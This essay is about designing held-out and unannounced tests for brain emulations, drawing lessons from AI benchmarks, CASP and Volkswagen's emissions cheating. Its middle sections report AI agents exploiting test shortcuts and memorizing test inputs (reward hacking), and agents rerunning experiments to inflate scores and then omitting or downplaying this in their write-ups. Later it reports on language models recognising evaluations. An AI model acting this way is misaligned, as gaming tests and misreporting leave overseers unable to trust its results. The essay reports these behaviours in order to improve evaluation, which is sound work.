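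The contests with the largest gaps are the most relevant to animal testing. One had a public test set of 90 items, and two others had private test sets of 209 and 100. Another had about 4,000 test items, but all were brain recordings from the same seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum to protect against overfitting.

### Leaked test items

Kaggle contestants never saw the answers to the private items, but language models learn from huge collections of text that may contain the test itself. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several ways the test can get in, including through copies of the benchmark's files, through blog posts and teaching materials that discuss its questions, and through developers who add test items on purpose. Removing exact copies from the training text still leaves paraphrases.

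A fresh copy of a test can reveal the effect. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, hired people to write 1,205 new problems to match the style and difficulty of GSM8k, a popular set of arithmetic word problems. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 22 percent of the time, compared with the 20 percent expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems, compared with 4.1 old ones.

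The models' accuracy fell by up to 8 percentage points on the new problems. Nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse, while the leading models of the time showed little drop. Models more likely to generate the old problems word for word tended to have larger drops, which suggests that some had partly memorized the test. Even overfitted models could still reason. Phi-2, for example, lost 6 points but solved over half of the new problems.

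Leakage can be much worse than this. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined four publicly available base models (language models that have had only their initial training) on 20 benchmarks. The researchers gave each model a test question and let it keep writing after its answer. Some models then produced other questions from the same test, with the correct answers. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96 percent of the problems in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, along with their reference solutions, and in one case it even copied a typo. The researchers then recalculated each model's average score, counting every reproduced item as wrong.

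| Base model | Average score | Score without leaked items |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 |

After the adjustment, ERNIE fell from first place to last. The adjustment is harsh because a model might have solved some leaked items without having seen them. But the researchers counted only items that a model reproduced in full, so they would have missed partial memorization and paraphrases. The corrected scores are rough, but they show that leakage can reverse a ranking, which years of tuning on ImageNet did not do.

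Hidden tests can leak too. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also had AI agents work on 63 Terminal-Bench tasks whose instructions leave out some rules that the hidden tests check. Kimi-K3.1-Pro stated such a rule anyway on 9 of them. For example, when a task asked for a four-part harmony, the model stated the exact vocal ranges that the tests would accept. The previous version of Kimi stated an omitted rule on only 1 of the 63. An automated judge made these counts, so they are approximate.

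Because an emulated fly isn't trained on web text, test results could leak into it only through the builder's knowledge of published experiments or through the data used to fit it. For example, a team might fit the emulation to a public collection of recordings that includes the trials used in the test suite.

### Picking the best of many variants

A developer can also gain from luck without seeing the test items. The website Chatbot Arena publicly ranks language models by the votes of visitors, who compare answers from two anonymous models and choose the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the site had let a few companies test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

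To see how much this could help, Singh and colleagues entered one of their own models twice under different names. The two copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the difference could easily have been due to chance. They also entered two versions of a larger model that had seemed about equally good in internal tests. Those scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine other models in between. Each experiment compared only two versions, so a company that chose among 27 could expect a larger advantage. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the site, and they disclosed this.

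Singh and colleagues recommended that the site publish every score permanently and limit how many versions a company may test at once, perhaps to three. Both rules would suit a set of animal tests, though the limit would be hard to enforce if builders could run the tests on their own computers.

### Tuning to a test's format

Training on material that resembles a test can raise scores even if none of it is in the test. Singh and colleagues trained versions of one model, varying the share of training data that came from Chatbot Arena. As the share rose from zero to 70 percent, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar questions, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. The model improved little on other tasks.

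Small changes to familiar tasks can reveal this kind of tuning. MaxxBench alters the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks from an existing benchmark, for example by requiring lowercase file names. When *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated the comparison, the altered tasks lowered DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score from 75.8 to 62.5 percent and Kimi-K3.1-Pro's from 83.8 to 68.0 percent. Some of the drop may have occurred because the altered tasks were harder, as apparently happened with ImageNet. A suite of animal tests could likewise move a wall, change the walking surface or release an odor from a different side.

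A model's score also depends on how testers connect it to the test. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 percent on a public set of puzzle games under the official setup. The same model scored 38.3 percent after OpenAI turned on two settings, one that let it keep its earlier reasoning and one that condensed long histories. A reader who saw only the two scores might have thought they came from very different models. The increase isn't necessarily a result of overfitting, since OpenAI already used both settings in its products. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* notes that every stage of running a benchmark involves choices like this, which makes scores hard to compare.

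Similarly, if one laboratory's fly emulation passes and another's fails, the difference may lie in the interfaces and not in the brain models.

### AI agents that exploit the tests

The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* mentions a study of 445 benchmark papers that found weaknesses in nearly all of the benchmarks. Human competitors can exploit such weaknesses, and researchers have recently measured how often AI agents do so when they have an honest alternative.

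*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) tested seven of the most capable agents then available on three kinds of data-modeling task. Each task contained an avoidable shortcut that raised the score on a public test but not on a hidden one. AI judges found that the final solution had exploited the shortcut in 57.1 percent of runs. The rate ranged from 21 percent for Kimi K2.5, which often ran no experiments, to 76 percent for Claude Opus 4.6.

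Half of the runs included an instruction to avoid shortcuts that would not generalize. This lowered the average rate of shortcut-taking by only 6.2 percentage points. GPT-5.4's rate fell from 62 to 38 percent, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose. Most agents that took the shortcut showed signs of recognizing the problem, so ignorance was usually not the cause.

Two of the results are relevant to small animal suites. The agents exploited the shortcut in 70.7 percent of runs when they had 100 samples, compared with 47.9 percent when they had 100,000. Prasad and colleagues suggest that more data makes an honest solution easier to find. The rate was highest, at 82.5 percent, in the task where the training data and the public test contained samples from the same sources, such as the same user or device, and more data did not lower it there.

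The second problem could easily arise with animals. If the same ten flies supply both the recordings used to fit an emulation and the behavior used to test it, the emulation may match the quirks of those flies rather than flies in general. Matching quirks would be desirable in an emulation of one particular fly, but misleading in a model of the species.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) is the experiment that most resembles a suite of animal tests. Agents had to write 30 substantial programs, from a small data reader to an operating system kernel. For each program, the agents could see an average of 59 tests, most of which checked one feature at a time. Another 93 tests, on average, were hidden and checked the same features in combination, such as a database sorting, grouping and filtering in a single request. The hidden tests added no new requirements, so a program that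 met the specification would pass both sets.

Every model could pass nearly all the visible tests, but many programs failed the hidden ones. The gap between the two pass rates reached about 21 percentage points for programs whose reference version was under 10,000 lines, and 100 points for those over 25,000. Among the worst tenth of runs, the gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in length, although length predicted the gap only roughly. More capable models had smaller gaps. Giving the agents more attempts did not reliably close the gap and often widened it in the worst cases. One agent submitted a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorized the test inputs.

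Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap as a measure of reward hacking, meaning that the agent raises its score without doing what the developer wanted. This seems too strong, because an honest programmer can also write features that work separately but fail together. The distinction may not matter much to testers, though, since the visible tests were misleading either way. Similarly, a fly emulation might pass separate tests of walking, grooming and following odors, yet behave unlike any real fly when it is dusty and smells food at the same time.

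Unclear tests seem to make exploitation more likely. In *EvilGenie* (2025), three companies' coding agents exploited the tests far more often when the problem was ambiguous. The study had only nine ambiguous problems and 145 clear ones, and it found no significant trend over time. A requirement that an emulated mouse "explore naturally" would be similarly ambiguous.

Agents can also mislead people about how they got a result. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a better way to train a language model. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on graphics processors. Epoch AI compared their methods with a recent human invention that neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for its slower training. Fable's method did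 not improve performance.

Both write-ups made the results look better than this. The agents had repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance variation would produce a higher score, and the transcripts show that both knew this would inflate their results. Fable described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them at all. Both write-ups also exaggerated how new their methods were.

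This evidence comes from two agents on one task, but a validation suite needs to prevent what they did. An AI builder that cannot improve its mouse emulation could run the suite with different random seeds and report the best run. Owen and Bye note that people would have to check all of such an agent's work carefully, which is another reason for testers to obtain the full record of runs.

### How an animal suite differs

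The reassuring results from ImageNet and Kaggle depend partly on large test sets. Suppose that contestants submit k programs without seeing any results, and that the test has n independent items, each marked right or wrong. On average, the luckiest program's score will exceed its true accuracy by at most

√(ln k / 2n).

The Kaggle accuracy contest with the most submissions had 35,247 of them and 249,344 public test items, which limits how much luck would add to the best score to about 0.5 percentage points. With the same number of submissions and only 30 items, the limit is 42 points. Luck would usually add less than this because many variants make the same mistakes. But builders who see their score after every attempt can exceed the limit by using each result to guide the next change.

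An animal suite might contain a few dozen well-studied behaviors. Measuring each one over thousands of trials makes the results more precise but adds no new behaviors, much as the 4,000 brain recordings in the Kaggle contest still came from seven people.

Replacing the items is also harder. Zhang and colleagues started with 2,108 arithmetic problems and kept 1,205, and anyone who can do arithmetic could have written more. A new test of fly behavior requires a behavior that researchers understand well, suitable equipment, and enough real flies to establish what is normal. If testers added 30 new behaviors, each marked pass or fail, the overall pass rate could be off by up to 18 points in either direction, so they could not reliably detect a drop of 8 points, the largest in the arithmetic study. But once a test exists in simulation, the builder can easily run it thousands of times.

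An emulation could also have far more free parameters per test. Image classifiers have many parameters, but researchers fit most of them to a separate training set, which in ImageNet has over a million pictures. A team building an emulation may have little behavioral data beyond the experiments that supply the test suite. If the team adjusted one threshold for each of the 127,400 neurons in the fly model by Shiu and colleagues, and tested the model on 30 behaviors, it would have more than 4,000 free parameters per test. Builders can avoid this, since the original model has only one free parameter for the whole brain.

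When scores fell on the new ImageNet pictures, researchers had to compare many models carefully to work out why. Testers of brain emulations can check more directly by running the same test on real animals. If an emulated fly does worse in a new arena and real flies do equally badly there, the arena is harder and the emulation may be fine. If the real flies do better, the emulation is at fault, though the result alone won't show whether the cause is tuning to the old tests or some other error.

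Finally, the decision to move from mice to humans would depend on a pass mark for the animal suite, and an 11-point drop can change which emulations pass even if their ranking stays the same. If a regulator had required 80 percent accuracy on ImageNet, several models would have passed on the old pictures but none on the new ones, where the best score was 72 percent. Tuning to the old pictures apparently had little to do with the drop, since slightly harder pictures were enough to cause it.

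A broadly capable model can lead the rankings and still fall short of a required standard. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the organization's standard for an employee, including the two at the top of its index of benchmark scores. Epoch AI found this out by giving the models real work, but nobody will be able to test an emulation method on a human brain before the first human emulation. The decision to proceed will therefore have to depend more on the animal results.

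## Held-out tests

A simple protection against tuning is to hide some of the tests. A held-out test is one whose content the builder has not seen and has not tuned against. For a fly emulation, it could work as follows:

1. An independent tester measures how real flies behave in a set of situations and keeps the results secret.
2. The builder hands over a finished copy of the emulation.
3. The tester runs that copy in the same situations and scores how closely it agrees with the flies.
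4. The tester tells the builder the result.

The tester can hide only the flies' responses or the situations as well. Whatever is hidden must be kept from everyone who can influence the emulation, including the people who design its interface and any AI system that suggests changes. The tester's report to the builder can be anything from one word to a full list of errors. A more detailed report helps the builder more but also reveals more about the hidden tests.

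### What to hold out

Testers can hold out anything from a few repeated trials to an entire species. The table runs from the weakest evidence to the strongest.

| Held out | What a pass suggests |
|---|---|
| Trials | the emulation predicts more of the same |
| Stimuli | it responds correctly to new input |
| Behaviors | circuits that nobody adjusted also work |
| Individuals | the result doesn't depend on one animal or one scan |
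| Species | the building method works on a brain it was not developed on |

At any of these levels, testers can also hold out perturbations, such as the effect of switching off a cell type.

ZAPBench, the benchmark for larval zebrafish, holds out both trials and a stimulus. Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues (2025), in *ZAPBench*, recorded 71,721 neurons in a single fish for about two hours. A jelly-like substance kept the fish still while computer-generated scenes moved around it, and electrodes picked up its attempts to swim (Lückmann and Januszewski, 2025, *Improving brain models with ZAPBench*). A model receives either 4 seconds or 4 minutes of brain activity and has to predict the next half minute. For eight of the nine kinds of scene, modelers may train on 70 percent of the recording and use another 10 percent to choose between models, with the remaining 20 percent kept for the test. The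 ninth scene, called TAXIS, appears only in the test.

Neural activity in new trials of a familiar scene can be easy to predict without any model of the brain. Many scenes repeat in the data Lueckmann and colleagues used, so they made a crude forecast by averaging each neuron's earlier responses to the same stimulus. Among models given 4 seconds of activity, only 53 of 120 runs beat this forecast at the end of the half-minute forecast period.

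One forecasting model, TiDE, did badly on TAXIS because it relied on information about the stimulus and had not been trained on this one. A model that worked from the raw video was the best overall when given 4 seconds of activity, but on TAXIS it was ahead for only one time step. The program that an AI system wrote to model a simulated zebrafish had similar trouble with a held-out condition.

ZAPBench, a research benchmark, would be a poor basis for approving an emulation. The whole recording is public, so only convention keeps modelers from training on the held-out parts. The data all come from one fish. Lueckmann and colleagues also note that the benchmark's noise ceiling is unknown, so a tester could not say how small an error to demand.

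Shiu and colleagues tuned their fly brain model on a feeding response and later checked it on grooming as well, which gives an idea of how a held-out test might work. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, 91 percent of 164 predictions were correct. Grooming wasn't hidden from the modelers, but they had nothing left to tune when they tested it. In a larger emulation with thousands of adjustable parameters, the tester would have to hide the behavior from the modelers to get the same assurance.

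### Holding out individuals

A model that works with one fly's wiring should presumably also work with another's. Yad and Nabila (2026), in *Reconstruction Differences Rival Individual Differences in the Fly Compass Connectome*, tested this on the circuit that tracks a fly's heading. They used connectomes of four flies, plus five alternative versions of the same flies' wiring that differed only in how researchers had filtered the connections, proofread the map or detected synapses.

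Yad and Nabila trained models to remember a heading after a visual cue had disappeared. The models were off by 0.3 to 1.6 degrees with the wiring they were trained on. When the researchers moved the trained parameters to another fly's wiring, matching the neurons one to one, the median error rose to between 82 and 92 degrees, where random guessing gives 90.

The models also failed on other maps of the same fly, so overfitting to an individual does not fully explain the errors. On one map, which differed from the original mainly in keeping weak connections that a filter had removed, the errors ranged from 13 to 74 degrees. Changing the strength of every connection by 1 percent raised the error to between 10 and 28 degrees. The models depended on such an exact balance of connections that almost any change would have broken them. Using a different program to detect synapses in one fly changed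 the measured wiring about 80 percent as much as switching between the two most similar flies.

Yad and Nabila then tried models they had trained with random noise to make them more robust. After moving a model to new wiring, they readjusted about 30 numbers, one for each cell type.

| New wiring | Median error before | Median error after |
|---|---|---|
| Same fly, different filtering | 45° | 8° |
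| Same fly, different synapse detector | 83° | 61° |
| Different fly | 88° | 57° |

A tester who holds out an individual therefore has to decide how much the builder may readjust. If no readjustment is allowed, a good method might fail because of an error in the map. Full retraining would make the test too easy, since Yad and Nabila could train models successfully on all four flies, and networks with thoroughly shuffled wiring also learned to hold a heading. Running the emulation on a second map of its own animal first would help. If it fails there, a failure on another animal would be weak evidence about individual differences.

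### Holding out a species

The staged plan relies on methods that work on new kinds of brain, so the most relevant test would hold out a whole species. Nobody has run such a test. A team could, for example, develop its methods on fruit flies, freeze every step from scanning to interface, and then apply the methods once to an insect species it had never modeled. A second attempt on the same species would be weaker evidence because the team would have learned from the first.

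One success would not prove much, because a method that works on only 5 percent of species would still have a 5 percent chance of succeeding on a randomly chosen one. To be 95 percent confident that a method works on at least 80 percent of species, a tester would need 14 successes in a row. The species would also have to be a fair sample of the brains in question, and it is hard to argue that any group of small animals is a fair sample for predicting success with humans.

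Simulated brains are a cheaper substitute. In *The Brain Emulation Challenge*, the Carboncopies Foundation describes a contest it has been developing around them. The organizers simulate a piece of brain tissue that performs some function and generate the data that instruments such as an electron microscope would collect from it. Participants try to turn these data into a working circuit. The organizers know the right answer exactly, which nobody does for a real brain. One practice example is a circuit of seven neurons that produces a spike when exactly one of its two inputs is active.

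To score an entry, the organizers run the original and the reconstruction on the same validation data and compare what they do. The Carboncopies Foundation's *Meaningful operations in core neuronal circuits* adds that participants also get similarity scores and a list of every change needed to make their wiring match the original. This feedback is excellent for learning, but it reveals the correct wiring. The same tissue therefore can't serve as a hidden test again, though the software can generate more.

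The foundation compares the simulated tissue to that of a newly discovered species. It concedes that some of its assumptions about how neurons encode information are almost certainly wrong. If builders practiced on many of these simulated brains, they could end up tuning their methods to the simulator, and a pass would then be weak evidence about real tissue. In December 2025, the foundation's newsletter *Carboncopies Connect* (2025) described the contest as approaching launch.

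### CASP

Biologists have run a successful contest with hidden answers since 1994. CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, tests methods for computing the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and related molecules. Experimenters tell the organizers about unpublished structures they have solved or are about to solve. The organizers release each molecule's sequence, and participants usually have two to four weeks to submit predicted shapes. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the experimental results, and *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* describes this evaluation as blind.

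The answers are not public when the predictions are due, so participants can't have trained on them. Each molecule is also new, so there are no earlier scores to tune against. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025) report in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* that 110 research groups made more than 128,000 submissions on 101 targets in the 2024 round.

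CASP has supported some claims of progress and cast doubt on others. In 2020, it showed that AlphaFold2, an AI system from Google DeepMind, often matched the accuracy of experiments on single proteins. Some people later claimed that deep learning had also solved the structures of RNA and DNA. But CASP (2026) notes that in the 2024 round such methods were usually no better than traditional ones, and that both did badly without a similar known structure to work from. A suite of animal tests would also need to be able to support or cast doubt on claims of progress.

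Predicting a protein's shape is a narrower task than emulating an animal. A protein usually has one main shape, which an experiment can measure precisely. CASP also tests only the prediction, which isn't enough for an emulation because it could get a fly's behavior right for the wrong reasons. Emulation builders could still follow CASP's schedule by committing to a prediction before the measurement becomes public.

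### How hidden tests wear out

Most suites would have to use their hidden tests more than once, and every result reveals something about them. Suppose a suite has 400 hidden items with two possible answers each, such as whether flies mostly turn left or right in a given situation. After each submission, the tester reports the percentage of correct answers. A builder with no knowledge of flies could exploit this as follows:

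1. Submit 100 sets of random answers. Each scores about 50 percent, but luck typically moves the score about 2 points up or down.
2. Reverse every answer in the sets that scored below 50 percent. The 100 sets now average about 52 percent.
3. For each item, choose the answer that most of the sets give.

On any item, about 52 of the 100 sets will now be right, with a standard deviation of 5. The majority is therefore right about 65 percent of the time. The builder would still score 50 percent on new items. In general, with n items and k reports, the final score is about

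Φ(√(2k / πn)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With 1,000 reports, the score on the 400 items would rise to about 90 percent. With 4,000 items and 100 reports, it would be only 55 percent.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a slightly weaker version that discards the low-scoring sets, which would give about 61 percent in this example. Hiding the situations as well as the answers wouldn't prevent the attack, because a model can compute an arbitrary but repeatable answer from whatever it senses, and the builder can combine 100 such models in the same way.

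An honest builder can get a similar result by accident. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst looking for variables that predict a label. The data had 10,000 variables and were pure noise, so no method could be expected to be right more than half the time on new data. The analyst kept variables that seemed to predict the label in both the training data and the held-out data. A model built from 500 of these variables scored over 63 percent on the held-out data, which was no longer an independent test because the analyst had used it to choose the variables.

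### Reporting less

Dwork and colleagues proposed a reusable holdout, an algorithm that controls what the builder learns. For an animal suite, it would work roughly like this:

1. The builder submits an emulation, and the algorithm compares its average score on the known tests with its average on the hidden ones.
2. If the two are close, the algorithm reports the known score, so the builder learns only that they agree.
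3. If they are far apart, it reports the hidden score with some random noise added and subtracts one from a budget, B.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The algorithm also adds noise to the threshold for "close", so that builders can't work out the hidden score by testing the boundary. Suppose the tester wants all m reports to be within τ of the truth, except with probability β. The number of hidden items needed is then at most proportional to

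(ln(m/β) / τ²) × min(B, √(B × ln(ln(m/β)/τ))).

The number of reports appears only inside a logarithm, so a builder can ask a huge number of questions if few of them reveal overfitting. In the experiment with random data, the algorithm prevented the false result.

However, the guarantee requires far too many hidden items for animal tests. With the constants in the proof and B = 10, a tester would need about 14 million hidden items for 100 reports to be accurate within 10 percentage points at 95 percent confidence. Dwork and colleagues used looser settings in their experiment and say those in the proof are not meant for direct use. The method also works best if the known and hidden tests are about equally hard. If the hidden tests involve new behaviors on which most emulations do worse, nearly every submission will use up some of the budget.

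Blum and Hardt's Ladder is simpler and was designed for public rankings. It reports a new score only if that score beats the builder's previous best by at least a fixed margin, η. Otherwise, it repeats the previous best. A score between 0 and 1 can improve by η at most about 1/η times, so most submissions reveal very little. After k submissions on n items, the error in the best reported score is, with high probability, at most proportional to

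(log(kn) / n)^(1/3).

Blum and Hardt proved that no method of reporting scores can guarantee an error smaller than the order of √(log k / n). If the tester reports every score, the random-guessing attack can produce an error proportional to √(k/n), which grows much faster with k.

A version of the Ladder barely changed the ranking of 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle contest, so the restriction seems to disadvantage honest contestants very little. The guarantee still requires many items, about 5,200 by its formula, to be 95 percent confident that the best score after 100 attempts is right to within 20 points.

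The protection weakens if one builder submits under several names. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of test items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A company with ten subsidiaries, or an AI system that can open accounts, could exploit this unless the tester checks who is behind each submission.

### A budget of attempts

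These guarantees cover every score that a builder receives, but approving an emulation requires only a pass or a fail, so a much smaller suite can work. If the tester draws the hidden tests at random from a large pool of situations, reports only "pass" or "fail", and stops at the first pass, then a builder making a third attempt has learned only that the first two failed. The builder could therefore have listed in advance what to submit first, what to submit after one failure, and so on, and none of the emulations on that list would depend on what the hidden tests are.

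Let r be the highest probability that any single unfaithful emulation passes a random draw of tests. The probability that at least one of k unfaithful attempts passes is then at most k × r. If the tester will accept a total risk of R, the budget is

k = R / r.

Dwork and colleagues use a similar argument, counting the possible histories of reports, to analyze a second algorithm called SparseValidate.

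In the following example, an emulation counts as unfaithful if it disagrees with the fly in at least 10 percent of the situations in the pool. A faithful emulation is assumed to fail 1 percent of them because of measurement noise, and the tester accepts a total risk of 5 percent.

| Hidden tests | Failures allowed | Faithful emulation passes | Unfaithful emulation passes, at most | Attempts allowed |
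|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 91% | 3.4% | 1 |
| 100 | 3 | 98% | 0.78% | 6 |
| 150 | 4 | 98% | 0.055% | 91 |
| 200 | 5 | 98% | 0.0039% | 1,291 |

The budget grows very quickly with the number of tests, but it shrinks just as quickly if the tester reports more about each failure. If the tester gave every failure one of ten grades, there would be ten possible histories before the second attempt and 100 before the third, and the tester would have to allow for all of them. With 150 tests, the budget would fall from 91 attempts to two.

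This calculation assumes the worst case, and real builders would rarely learn that much from a grade, but it gives testers a number they can defend. All builders who use the same hidden tests have to share the allowed attempts, so with 150 tests, ten laboratories would get nine attempts each. Builders who need more detailed feedback can get it from a separate set of practice tests. Once the attempts are used up, the tester can publish the hidden tests for practice and replace them.

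The calculation covers only situations like those in the pool. If the pool has no tests of sleep, an emulation that never sleeps could pass.

### Difficulties with animals

Animal tests are hard to keep secret because much of the relevant science is public. A well-read builder, human or AI, could guess many of the tests without a leak.

The calculation above can be badly wrong if the builder correctly guesses some of the hidden tests, even if nobody leaks them. Suppose the suite has 100 hidden tests and allows three failures. The builder anticipates 70 of them and tunes the emulation until it passes those, but it still fails 10 percent of situations like the other 30. Its chance of passing the suite is then about 65 percent, compared with 0.8 percent if the builder had anticipated none of the tests.

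Testers could make results harder to predict by drawing conditions at random, such as an odor, a wind speed, a level of hunger and a floor surface, and then measuring what flies do in that combination. A builder who had read the literature would know about each factor separately but not how they interact. Somebody would have to run these experiments, because no paper reports the results.

Hiding data also prevents builders from using it to improve the emulation. ZAPBench keeps a fifth of the recording from eight scenes, and all of the ninth, out of training. Holding out whole individuals loses more. Yad and Nabila had connectomes from only four flies, so holding one out would hide a quarter of what they knew about how flies differ. A tester can reduce the loss by holding data back for a limited time. CASP's targets generally become public after the predictions are in, so modelers can then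 learn from them.

Builders may want to retrain an emulation on the hidden data after it passes. The new version is probably at least as good, but nobody has tested it. A tester could keep a small second set of hidden data to test the retrained version.

### Who holds the tests

The builder can't hold the hidden tests, and a competing builder shouldn't either. In CASP, experimenters supply the answers, a center at the University of California, Davis, handles the data, and outside scientists judge the results. These assessors may not compete in the part of the contest they judge, and participants may not contact them directly. CASP's *Target Submission Instructions* ask experimenters not to release a structure in any form before predictions close, including in preprints, conference abstracts or pictures on a website.

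This kind of independence is affordable. The US National Institutes of Health awarded the CASP center $638,990 in fiscal year 2023, according to the grant record *Center for Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP)*. That excludes the experiments, which other grants pay for.

CASP can publish its questions and hide only the answers because it uses each target once. An animal suite that reuses its situations would have to hide them too, so, unlike in CASP, the builder would have to submit the model itself to the tester. A company may be reluctant to hand over a valuable model, and a mouse emulation might need a very large computer. The tester could run it at a neutral computing center where neither side can copy the other's files. The builder would have to submit the interface along with the brain model, since otherwise the builder could adjust the interface for each situation.

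### Can laboratories keep producing fresh tests?

One reply to these difficulties is that hidden tests don't have to last. Thousands of biologists measure new things about animal behavior every year. If they gave testers their results a few weeks before publication, builders would always face questions with no public answers.

Structural biology shows that a steady supply of held-out tests is possible. CASP has obtained about 1,300 targets over sixteen rounds, roughly 80 per round, and it rewards suppliers with co-authorship of papers about the results. Related projects run more often. According to *A fully automated benchmarking suite to compare macromolecular complexes*, CAMEO assesses automated prediction servers every week, and CAPRI, a contest to predict how proteins fit together, holds a new round about every six months.

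A rough estimate suggests that the same could work for flies. Suppose a round needs 150 new tests. In 2024, 56 groups supplied CASP's 101 targets, or about 1.8 each, and at that rate 150 tests would require about 83 laboratories. If each test measures how often flies do something, it needs about 96 flies to estimate that rate to within 10 percentage points at 95 percent confidence. That comes to 14,400 flies, or about 170 per laboratory. If one person can test 20 flies a day, one person at each laboratory could finish in about nine working days.

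That seems feasible every year or two, but people outside the small field of brain emulation would have to do most of the work. Few fly laboratories would delay publication without a reward. Their experiments would also cluster around fashionable questions, so an organizer would have to commission some of the tests to keep the pool representative, and the budget depends on that.

Held-out tests could also become harder to supply as emulations improve. CASP now asks mainly for molecules that AlphaFold3 gets wrong, and its organizers say this makes good targets harder to find. Selecting hard cases is a good way to direct research, but it would make a pass rate hard to interpret. A suite used to decide whether to move on to a larger brain should still include some tests drawn at random.

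Mice would be far more expensive, and using 14,400 of them would be hard to justify ethically, so testers would have to put the same hundred or so animals through many tests. The results would share the quirks of those animals. Individuals to build new emulations from are even scarcer, because each one requires a new connectome. Researchers have finished only a handful of connectomes for flies and none for mice.

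## Unannounced behavioral probes

In an unannounced probe, the tester presents a situation without telling the builder, or giving the emulation any sign, that the result will count. The situation can be quite ordinary. In a held-out test, by contrast, everyone knows that a test is taking place, but the builder doesn't know which situations it contains or how real animals behaved in them.

Hiding when a test is taking place matters if an emulation behaves like the animal only when its surroundings look like a test. Suppose every hidden test of a fly emulation begins with a reset, places the fly in the center of an evenly lit round arena, and lasts one minute. The emulation might pass hundreds of these tests, with odors and shadows that nobody had used before, and still behave wrongly two hours into a continuous run in a cluttered room.

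A builder could arrange this on purpose, but it could also happen by accident, because most data for fitting an emulation come from laboratory setups. Zanichelli and colleagues note that large-scale neural recordings from freely behaving animals are still limited. Tuning a model to data from restrained animals in standard arenas may make it accurate only under those conditions.

### Volkswagen's diesel cars

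The best-known case of deliberate test recognition involved about 590,000 diesel cars that Volkswagen sold in the United States. The US Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* (2017) describes how it worked. Regulators measured exhaust gases while a car drove in place on rollers, following a published sequence of speeds. Volkswagen's software recognized the sequence and turned the emissions controls fully on. During other driving, it reduced them substantially, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

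The Justice Department's published plea agreement gives more detail. Volkswagen's supervisors realized they could not design an engine that would both meet the new limits and attract enough customers. They also knew which test sequences the regulators would use. Around 2012, some cars developed hardware failures, and engineers suspected that the software was leaving them in test mode on the road. They changed it so that cars started in road mode and switched to test mode when the software detected a test. To improve detection, they also had it check the steering wheel's angle, because nobody turns the wheel when a car is on rollers.

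Hiding the content of a test may not be enough if the setup still shows that a test is under way. A secret sequence of speeds would have made it harder for the software to recognize the test from a published sequence, but the car would still have been on rollers with its steering wheel straight.

Thompson, Carder and colleagues at West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road. For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), they put portable instruments in three diesel cars and drove them over five routes in California. One Volkswagen exceeded the limit by a factor of 15 to 35, and another by 5 to 20. On the official laboratory cycle, the same two cars emitted 0.022 and 0.016 grams per kilometer, well below the limit of about 0.043. Cold engines could not explain the difference, since the engines were already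 warm in the road tests.

The choice of roads affected the results. The second Volkswagen met the limit on flat highway with the cruise control on, so it would have passed a study confined to such roads. The third car, from another manufacturer, met the limit on most routes but exceeded it about tenfold on a mountain road. A failure outside the laboratory therefore does not prove cheating.

Establishing the cause also took a long time. According to the Justice Department, Volkswagen employees gave regulators innocent technical explanations for more than 18 months. A tester who finds that an emulated fly behaves wrongly outside the standard arena could hear similar explanations, and some of them might be true.

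On September 25, 2015, a week after formally accusing Volkswagen of using software to cheat emissions tests, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) added new screening for such software (*Learn About Volkswagen Violations*). *EPA Conducted Confirmatory Testing* (Bunker, 2015), a letter to manufacturers, announced that the agency might test any vehicle under conditions that drivers could reasonably expect in normal use. Good Morning America reported that the EPA official Christopher Grundler would not describe the tests to carmakers, saying, "They don't need to know." This policy mostly hides what the tests contain, because a manufacturer still knows when the EPA has its car. Volkswagen's 2017 settlement came closer to testing normal use by requiring road measurements with portable equipment.

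### Recognition by AI models, and by emulations

Language models can distinguish tests from ordinary use to some extent. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of each of six models to separate evaluation prompts from ordinary ones. Every classifier had an AUROC above 0.7, meaning it would rank a random evaluation prompt above a random ordinary one more than 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

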